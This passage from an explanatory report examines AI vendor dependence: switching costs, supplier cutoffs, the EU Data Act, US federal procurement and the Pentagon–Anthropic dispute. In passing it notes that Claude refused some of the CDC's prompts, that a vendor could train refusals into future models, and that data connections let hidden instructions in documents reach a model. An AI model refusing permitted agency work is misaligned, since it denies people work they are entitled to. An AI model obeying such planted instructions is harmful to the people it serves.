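The estimate for prompts comes from the insurer's case, where two handlers would need over four weeks to mark 1,000 summaries. A second move would be faster because the insurer could reuse the old claims and the handlers' notes on what a good summary contains. The figure for agents is DoorDash's own estimate for replacing one deeply embedded model.

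Organisations can easily underestimate how much staff habits tie them to a vendor. The drug company Moderna has more than 4,000 custom versions of ChatGPT, according to Costa. If only a tenth of them are worth keeping and each takes half a day to rebuild, the work would take one person 1,600 hours, or ten months. Contracts come last because engineers can't shorten them. Costa notes that Microsoft and Google put pressure on customers mostly by bundling AI with office software, not through their APIs, so an insurer may already be paying for an assistant it never chose.

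### How much a vendor could overcharge

Suppose leaving would cost the insurer $30,000, half for marking summaries and half for engineers, lawyers and security staff. Spread over two years, that is $1,250 a month. On an $8,000 monthly bill, the vendor could charge about 16% more than an equally good rival before the insurer saved money by leaving. If the insurer used GPT-6 Luna for $100 a month, the price could rise more than thirteenfold.

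Vendors can't easily exploit this dependence, because they publish one price list and need it to attract new customers. When OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices in November, existing customers got the lower prices too. A large customer with a privately negotiated price is more exposed at renewal, when the vendor can reasonably guess what leaving would cost.

### Customers that lost access

Companies that resell models inside their own products can lose access abruptly. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, which makes an AI coding tool, less than a week's notice that it was ending nearly all of its direct supply of Claude 3.x models. Windsurf, which Cognition later bought, described its stopgaps in *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (Cognition, 2025). It looked for capacity at other hosts, removed Claude from free accounts, cut its rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter and let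 users connect their own Anthropic accounts.

Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. It would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", he said, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. OpenAI never completed the purchase, and by 16 July Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4.

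Cursor, a coding tool, had more warning that it would lose OpenAI's models. On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models on 12 November. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner, according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026). OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days, but refused to supply future models, including Astra. It said that Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before and that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms.

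The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that includes Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). OpenAI says the deal strengthens protections around how its models and their output can be used. Still, developers had faced three months of uncertainty about a tool they used every day.

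Windsurf and Cursor both competed with their suppliers. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX bought Cursor to take on rivals including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The research firm IDC concluded in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that OpenAI's decision turned access to models into a means of competing. The December agreement is some evidence against that, since the rivalry had continued. Cursor also had other models to offer, including Grok 4.5, which it had released with SpaceX's AI division in July, so OpenAI had less leverage than it seemed to, as Constantin (2026) pointed out at the time in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*.

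An insurer doesn't compete with AI developers, so its exposure is mostly indirect, through its claims software or its programmers' tools. Windsurf's users could still reach Claude with their own API accounts, and OpenAI's plan would have let Cursor's users do the same. A company that depends on AI inside another firm's product can protect itself cheaply by opening its own account with the model's developer.

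A vendor can also cut off a customer because of who owns it, even if the two don't compete. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies under Chinese control because, it said, Chinese law can compel them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services (Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025)). The rule covers any company with a majority owner in a country such as China, including its operations abroad, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). The insurer would lose access to Claude if a Chinese group bought 51% of it, even if all its staff and servers stayed in the EU.

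Anthropic has also limited the software that customers can use with its flat-fee monthly subscriptions. Tools such as OpenCode logged in through a subscriber's account to run agents that used far more computing power than a person typing. Anthropic first blocked tools that disguised themselves as its own client, citing technical instability, VentureBeat reported. In April 2026 it stopped letting customers use their subscriptions with outside agent tools such as OpenClaw, though they could still pay for that use separately (Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026)). A month later it restored access through a separate monthly credit, and OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Subscribers mainly lost a favourable price rather than access to the model, and the changes would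 not have affected a company paying per token.

Governments can cut off customers too. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic switched both off for everyone to be sure of complying with a US order to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees (Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*). The US government relaxed the controls on 30 June, after what Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls a fragile truce.

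An older Claude model would have been an adequate backup during those 18 days, because the order named only the two new models. Buying from a second American developer might not have helped a European customer much. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### When an open-weight developer changes the terms

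The licence of a downloaded model generally stays the same, so the risk is that the next version will have stricter terms. Z.ai's GLM-5 had no significant restrictions on use, but GLM-5.3 added the clause with the $10 billion threshold. Few insurers would reach that threshold, but a large one might, and its lawyers would have to read every new licence before an upgrade.

A developer can also stop releasing open-weight models. Kulp reports that Meta sidelined Llama, once the best-known open-weight family, and did not signal a return to open weights until August 2026, with a model called Muse Glimmer. Companies that had built on Llama had to look elsewhere for a successor.

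When HashiCorp tightened the licence of its infrastructure tool Terraform in 2023, other companies kept developing the last open version under a new name, which they could do because programmers can improve code a little at a time. Keeping an old AI model competitive, however, takes large amounts of computing power, so customers are more likely to move to another developer's weights. The insurer could fine-tune the new model on the same examples and test it on the same claims, so those two collections matter more to it than any single model.

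### What the defences cost

The banks JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs route employees' requests to AI models through their own software, which translates each request into the format of whichever model the bank has chosen and sends back the answer. JPMorgan's version, LLM Suite, serves more than 200,000 employees. It started with OpenAI's models, but the bank designed it to take others so as "not to be beholden to any one model provider", as Costa quotes its data chief. Goldman's assistant works with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

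The layer costs little compared with the work it makes necessary. Costa points out that a company with three vendors must carry out three security reviews, negotiate three data-processing agreements and read three kinds of technical documentation. Its finance department must also reconcile bills that use different units. The layer makes switching possible but not safe, because a prompt that works well on Claude may work badly on Gemini. A company that buys the layer can also become dependent on that supplier instead.

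Shared standards reduce the work of reconnecting data. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 and OpenAI and Google later adopted. The insurer writes one small program that lists what its claims database can do, such as "find a claim by number", and what information each action needs. Any AI application that supports the protocol can read the list and call those actions. The insurer must still check that each new model picks the right action. Every connection is also another route for instructions hidden in a claimant's letter.

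Contract terms can protect a customer, but only if the vendor agrees to them. The most useful terms would set a minimum notice period for ending supply and keep the service running through a change of ownership. Cursor's custom contract gave it 76 days' notice, whereas Windsurf had less than a week. The insurer's two handlers could test a replacement in 76 days but not in a week. A customer with an $8,000 monthly bill has little power to negotiate such terms, and vendors tend to give their best discounts in return for long commitments, which make leaving harder.

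Some companies build their own model on open weights. Harvey, the legal AI company, released its first in-house model in the summer of 2026, which it made by further training Moonshot's Kimi K3. A day later Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and business information, announced a model built on Alibaba's Qwen at a reported cost of $40 million (Yicai's *China's Open, Application-Focused AI Framework Is Winning Over Global Enterprises* (2026)). Kimi K3 had come out in mid-July, so Harvey released its own model within seven weeks of the base model.

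Jacob Cooke, who wrote the article, runs a marketing company that fine-tuned Qwen and Kimi on 15 years of its own sales data. Cooke, who has a stake in the approach, argues that an American vendor would have captured part of every efficiency gain through its prices. Kulp found that software companies such as SmartBear also want to avoid the risk that an AI lab will launch a competing product.

The insurer's bill is $8,000 a month, so $40 million would cover it for more than 400 years. Spending that much to build a model makes sense for a company that sells AI to thousands of customers and would lose its business if a supplier became a rival. Fine-tuning a small open-weight model costs far less.

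Keeping a tested spare model costs even less. If each summary saves a handler five minutes, the saving across 100,000 files is worth $375,000 a month, and 18 days without any model would cost $225,000. One such outage every five years would cost an average of $3,750 a month. Marking 300 of a spare model's summaries every quarter would cost $1,500 a month, so the insurer should keep a spare ready even if it never signs a second large contract.

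### What the EU Data Act requires

The Data Act, an EU law that has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services a right to leave. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*, a law firm's annotated copy of the switching rules, sets out the procedure. For the insurer it would work like this:

1. The insurer gives notice. The contract can't require more than two months.
2. The vendor has 30 days to help complete the move and must keep the service running meanwhile. If that is technically unfeasible, it has 14 working days to explain why and can take up to seven months. The insurer can also extend the period once, for as long as it thinks it needs.
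3. The insurer then has at least 30 days to retrieve its data before the vendor erases them.

The insurer can take with it its inputs, its outputs and the records its use generated, but not the vendor's trade secrets. Vendors may charge what the move costs them until 12 January 2027, and nothing after that. The charge matters less for text than for photographs or video. A year of the insurer's files is about 43 gigabytes of plain text, which would cost about $4 to transfer at a typical 9 cents per gigabyte.

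The Act doesn't mention language models, so its reach depends on what the customer is buying. The rules cover services that give customers computing resources they can configure and expand on demand. Germany's regulator excludes services such as music streaming, where the customer only uses the result, in Bundesnetzagentur's *Data processing services and provider switching*. The lawyer Ian Gauci applies that test to AI (Gauci, in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*):

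| Service | Do the switching rules apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model API billed per token | Probably | The customer in effect buys computing power |
| Models through AWS or Azure | Almost certainly | The underlying cloud service is already within the rules |
| Chat service for businesses | Unclear | The more the customer can configure, the stronger the case |
| Ordinary consumer chat app | Probably not | The customer buys answers, much like streamed music |
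| Service built mainly for one customer | Partly exempt | The Act has an exception for custom work |

The European Commission's guidance on this point isn't binding, and Gauci expects the boundary to depend on how the EU's Court of Justice interprets the definition. Gauci also writes that the Act gives customers no way to obtain a model's weights, so a fine-tuned copy would probably stay with the vendor.

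Leaving may also cost more than the ban on switching charges suggests. EU governments are negotiating changes that would expressly let cloud companies charge early termination penalties in fixed-term contracts, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) describes the switching rules as among the most disputed parts of those changes. An insurer that signs for three years should therefore read the termination clause before relying on its right to leave at two months' notice.

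The Act also does not help customers that a vendor drops. It protects those who choose to leave, as Constantin noted when OpenAI gave Cursor notice.

### The case for one vendor

Unlike JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley formed a deep partnership with OpenAI. In 2023 it gave its financial advisers an assistant, built on GPT-4, that searches the bank's own research. Costa treats this approach as the exception among large banks, but it has practical advantages.

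A bank with one vendor has one security review to keep up to date, one set of data terms to monitor and one tool for its staff to learn. Its engineers can use features that only that vendor offers, whereas a layer built to work with every model tends to support only the features that all the models share. Vendors also tune their tools to their own models, which may explain some of the extra repairs at Pegatron after its developer stopped using Claude and Claude Code.

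The main objection to relying on one vendor is that the best vendor changes. By Menlo Ventures' estimates, OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on models nearly halved between 2023 and 2025, while Anthropic's more than tripled. A company that built everything around OpenAI in 2023 would have missed out as many buyers came to prefer Claude for coding over the next two years. But the loss may have been small for a bank that mainly wanted to search its own research, since OpenAI's models also improved. Neither Morgan Stanley nor its rivals have published results that would show which approach worked better.

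Nor does the fact that only 11% of teams changed vendor in a year settle the matter. Satisfied customers and trapped ones both stay.

An organisation's size strongly affects how dependent it becomes on its vendor, because a second vendor is easier to justify when the bill is larger. If reviewing, connecting and testing a second vendor costs $30,000 a year, the insurer would have to save 31% of its $96,000 annual bill to break even. Costa puts large companies' average spending on language models at about $7 million a year. Even if a second vendor cost such a company $300,000 a year, it would break even by saving about 4%, and it might get a discount that large at its next renewal by credibly threatening to move work elsewhere.

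A company that sells AI products has a stronger reason to use several vendors, because its supplier may become its competitor. The same is true of a company that can't stop work for a week, or whose owner or nationality could make it the target of an American order. The insurer can sensibly use one vendor for its daily work, on a short contract, provided it keeps its own marked claims and a spare open-weight model that has passed the same test.

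## How do governments choose?

Like the insurer, a government can leave a vendor whose terms it dislikes, but it can also use the law against that vendor. In February 2026 President Trump ordered every US federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models, because the company would not lift two limits on their military use.

In ordinary purchases, public buyers have less freedom than companies. An insurer could let its claims handlers try three models for a month and buy the one they liked. An EU ministry that wants to spend more than about €140,000 on software generally has to advertise the contract, state in advance how it will judge the bids, and treat all bidders equally. A losing bidder can challenge the result in court. The tender might take a year, and the ministry could end up signing for a model that is already out of date.

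Some government work is also secret, so a defence ministry may need a model on a network with no outside connection, which rules out a vendor's ordinary API. Officials also have to justify their choices to auditors, legislators and judges. The Anthropic dispute is better documented than most private disputes with vendors because a judge quoted both sides' emails in a public ruling.

### Security authorisation and the White House rules

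The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the US government's security check for cloud services. Federal agencies generally need a service to pass it before they put government data there. The check works like this:

1. The vendor documents its security controls, such as who can log in and how it encrypts data. It needs about 160 controls for low-risk data and over 400 for data whose loss could do severe harm.
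2. An accredited outside assessor tests the controls.
3. Federal officials review the results and authorise the service.
4. Other agencies reuse the file instead of repeating the work, while the vendor keeps reporting on its security.

In 2025 the programme opened a faster route to authorisation, with more automated checks, and gave AI services priority. Claude received authorisation at the High level that June, and the Pentagon's equivalent for sensitive unclassified data, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Authorisation covers how a service protects data, so an agency still has to test whether the model's answers are right.

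FedRAMP favours large vendors, which can spread the cost of the paperwork over many customers. An agency that prefers an open-weight model can run it on a cloud platform that already has authorisation, or on its own machines if its security officials approve the system.

The main White House rules are two memos that the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Under M-25-21, agencies must test "high-impact" AI, such as AI used to decide who gets a benefit, before using it, and must keep people in charge of the results. Under M-25-22, which applies to new purchases since October 2025, agencies must stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, ask for terms that make data and models easy to move, and favour American products where the law allows. A third memo, from December 2025, requires the language models that agencies buy to be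 "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral.

The buying memo does not cover national security systems, so the Pentagon sets its own terms for those.

### The one-dollar agreements

In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, offered agencies three leading AI services for $1 or less each. The first was ChatGPT Enterprise, at $1 per agency for a year (GSA, 2025). Costa notes that Claude followed at $1 and Gemini at $0.47, with all three offers made within fifteen days. In September GSA added xAI's Grok at $0.42 (GSA, 2025).

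The usual price had been $191 per user per year, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. An agency with 1,000 users paid $1 instead of $191,000. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders under this programme, OneGov, and about 3.4 million people had access to at least one of the tools (FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026)).

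Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argued in a March 2026 paper that such prices make a purchase look low-risk while the real costs come later. She expected people to keep using whatever they had learned, even though they would not be technically locked in to one product. She also expected agencies to have lost their bargaining power by the time they renewed. Federal procurement rules, she noted, warn against below-cost entry prices for the same reason.

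The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offers were due to end on 30 September 2026. GSA replaced the ChatGPT offer with a 27-month OpenAI agreement starting on 1 October. Agencies now pay half the normal price for the tokens they use, with no minimum order and no platform fee. State, local and tribal governments can also use the agreement. Under the distributor's terms, Gemini customers would have to renew at a price per user. FedScoop reported in September that GSA had announced no renewal plans for Gemini or Claude.

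The OpenAI renewal was milder than Tillipman's argument would suggest, but an agency's bill now depends on how much its staff use the models, and they formed their habits when use was almost free. Suppose 1,000 staff each put 20 questions a day to GPT-6.2 Sol, with 3,000 tokens of input and 500 of output per question. At half the list price, a working year would cost about $27,500. Switching to agents that used seven times as many tokens would raise that to about $192,500, slightly more than the old subscriptions. The discount keeps bills low only while OpenAI's list prices stay low.

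GSA's reported savings deserve some scepticism. It credits AI agreements with saving about $1.4 billion for roughly 3.5 million employees, or $400 each. That is more than twice the old price of a ChatGPT subscription, so the total probably counts several products per person, including many that agencies would never have bought at full price.

Trump's order against Anthropic inadvertently tested how dependent agencies had become on Claude. According to the court's order, GSA suspended Claude on its shared AI service, the federal personnel office blocked it with immediate effect, and the Treasury removed it from its systems, all within a week of 27 February 2026. Civilian agencies could evidently drop one vendor quickly when three rivals cost a dollar or less. However, they had had the cheap version of Claude for only six months, and nobody has published how much work the change disrupted.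 The Pentagon, where contractors had built Claude into their own products, gave itself 180 days to stop using it.

Taking tools away can also lead staff to use them without their employer's knowledge. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study from July in which 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools that their organisation had not approved.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

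American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, and Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar awards. Anthropic's terms for military customers always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding.

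In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons. He also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

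In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of Defense (which the administration now calls the Department of War), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. The same month, an Anthropic executive reportedly raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about Claude's role in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic said this was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

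Events then moved quickly:

- On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei to accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Otherwise he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.
- On 26 February Amodei publicly refused.
- On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own Pentagon deal within hours, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.
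- On 4 March Anthropic received the formal notice. The same morning Emil Michael, the official who had written the Pentagon's risk assessment and was also negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract.
- On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

### Two laws and two rulings

Two US laws define supply-chain risk differently. Section 3252, the older one, covers risks to sensitive national security systems from "an adversary". The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers a wider range of products and includes risks from "any person". Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review decisions under the 2018 law.

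| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | The same acts, plus extracting data or otherwise "manipulating" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
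| Effect | The designation under this law, Trump's order and Hegseth's wider boycott cannot take effect | Claude stays out of the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work for it |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the law was aimed at covert sabotage, and that openly insisting on contract terms did not qualify. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which violates the First Amendment. The law requires the Pentagon to explain which milder measures it considered, and it had not done so. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose a different vendor.

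In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case ran. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had good reason to think Claude might not perform as needed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. Katsas wrote that the 2018 law requires no bad motive because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

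The two courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin concluded that it wanted to make an example of a critic. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. The record partly supports both accounts. The Pentagon had demanded that term for months before the designation, but Michael's assessment also cites Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which is a complaint about speech.

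On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 20 November Morse wrote that a rehearing was likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026), but the designation stands for now.

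The rulings affect companies that were not part of the dispute. After the courts' first, temporary decisions in the spring, MeriTalk explained that defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and the September ruling keeps that limit. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that runs one AI system for all its clients might find that simpler than proving which work involved Claude.

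Estimates of the damage to Anthropic differ because they concern different measures. The California court accepted evidence that the full set of measures, including Hegseth's boycott, could cut the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Amodei said the formal designation alone would not affect the "vast majority" of customers, in a statement that the D.C. Circuit quoted in April (The Volokh Conspiracy (2026)). Federal interest in the company's models also continued, with news outlets reporting by April that the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying Anthropic's Mythos model.

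### Does a vendor's control protect the buyer or endanger it?

The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic could switch Claude off or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic showed, without rebuttal, that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it or see what staff type into it. The military version includes software that scores prompts for risk, but the software can't block anything and Anthropic doesn't receive the scores, so the two prohibitions existed only in the contract.

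The government then shifted to a stronger argument about the next version. A vendor can't edit an installed model, but it trains every replacement and could build new refusals into one. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the May hearing Katsas said it made little difference whether the court considered today's model or the one the Pentagon would need three months later. He added in his ruling that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

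In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, had trouble with the ordinary commercial version of Claude because it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem, but an army could not wait for such a fix during an operation.

Testing reduces this risk. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before using it, and they would probably notice one that refused routine military tasks, but they would be less likely to find behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. The same is true of every proprietary model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" AI. The worry about future versions is therefore a better reason for the Pentagon to keep several vendors, or an open-weight model that it can retrain itself,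 than to exclude one vendor and sign with another whose next model is just as hard to inspect.

Supporters of the Pentagon also object on principle. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a pro-Trump think tank that filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, says a company can't expect to be embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can't remove Anthropic's managers as they can a president. Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting gives this objection some support. He says Anthropic told officials they would have to call the company for permission to make an exception.

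The history weakens Thayer's objection, though. Anthropic's two limits were in its terms before Claude became embedded, and the Pentagon later asked to change them. A restriction that the buyer can read before signing is also easier to plan around than one hidden in a model's training. And a vendor that has tested its own model may know better than a general where the model fails, in which case a limit protects soldiers and bystanders from a tool that isn't ready.

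At the hearing, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Anthropic's supply-risk label "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In her dissent, she warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, other vendors will be less willing to tell the Pentagon what their models do badly, which would leave the department less safe.

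Other public bodies can avoid much of this by agreeing on permitted uses with the vendor before they build on a model. A police force, for example, could ask the vendor in writing whether officers may use the model to search surveillance footage, and who would settle any later disagreement.

### Leaving, building and signing

Most governments have less bargaining power than the Pentagon, and they have handled their dependence on foreign suppliers in different ways. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein decided to replace Microsoft's software with open-source alternatives. In October 2025 it finished moving over 40,000 mailboxes off Microsoft's email system, and that December it said almost 80% of its workplaces outside the tax administration had switched from Microsoft Office to LibreOffice. The state expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026 against a one-off investment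 of €9 million, which should pay for itself in about seven months. These are the state's own figures. Some staff complained that the move disrupted their email.

The programme covers office software, which matters for AI because Microsoft sells its assistant as part of that software. An office that has left Microsoft Office can choose its AI model separately, but its staff lose a ready-made assistant that works inside their documents.

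Switzerland funded its own model, Apertus, which two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre trained on a public supercomputer and released in September 2025. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Its makers also published the training data and code, so a Swiss hospital can find out what the model was trained on, which it can't do with Kimi or Claude. But Apertus is a small fraction of the size of the largest open-weight models and was never close to the leading ones in ability. It suits translation or simple summaries better than long agentic tasks.

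South Korea tried to get closer to the frontier by making companies compete for public computing power and data. In January 2026 the science ministry eliminated Naver, one of the country's largest technology companies, from the contest. Naver's model reused weights from Alibaba's Qwen to process images, and the ministry wanted models that Korean companies had trained from scratch. It can be hard to define a domestic model, since developers everywhere build on published weights.

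Britain signed memoranda of understanding with two American labs, Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July, covering the use of AI in public services and the sharing of information on security risks. Neither is legally binding or commits the government to buy anything. Purchases followed separately. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that 2,500 Ministry of Justice staff would use ChatGPT Enterprise, and in January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for its public website.

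| Government | What it did | What it gained | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schleswig-Holstein | Replaced a US supplier's office software | Lower licence fees, and a free choice of AI supplier | A ready-made assistant inside its documents |
| Switzerland | Paid for an open model | Full control and known training data | Ability close to the leading models |
| United Kingdom | Signed with US labs | Early use of the strongest models | Protection if a US order cuts off supply |

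The British approach proved vulnerable in June 2026, when the US order aimed at foreign nationals, including British officials, led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. A memorandum gives a government no right to supply. The Swiss model would have kept working, though it could not have replaced Fable on difficult tasks. Like the insurer, a ministry could use an American model for most work and keep an open-weight one as a backup.

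### Which governments bar Chinese models?

Most existing bans followed the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025.

| Government | Date | What it barred |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | January 2025 | DeepSeek's AI service in government departments and critical infrastructure |
| Texas | January 2025 | DeepSeek's app on state employees' government devices |
| Australia | February 2025 | DeepSeek's products, apps and web services on federal government systems and devices |
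| South Korea | February 2025 | Access to DeepSeek from computers at several ministries, including defence |
| Czech Republic | July 2025 | DeepSeek's products in the state administration |
| United States | December 2025 | DeepSeek's AI in Pentagon systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon |

These bans mainly address data sent to China. The Czech cybersecurity agency exempted DeepSeek models that an organisation runs locally with no contact with the company's servers. The American defence law is broader and covers the company's AI wherever it runs.

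A ban on DeepSeek's products doesn't cover the strong models that its rivals Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba have since released, though a government may have other rules that do. An agency could also use a Chinese model without knowing it, through a coding tool like Cursor's Composer 2. The House committees' proposed federal bar on all Chinese-developed models would cover the rivals' models, but it would prevent unknowing use only if suppliers had to disclose which models their products contain.

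A ban also leaves agencies needing a cheap alternative. The bill that The Star reported in September addresses this need more directly, because it would encourage the use of American open-weight models as well as publicise the risks of Chinese ones. It had advanced in Congress but had not become law. If it doesn't pass by 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

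Published warnings about AI risks could help small public bodies most. A town council can't run the hijacking tests that CAISI runs, and it may not know that results for a model released in 2025 can be a poor guide to its successor. If the warnings named specific versions and included American models, the council could use them to choose between products. A general warning about Chinese AI wouldn't help it judge whether an American alternative was any safer.
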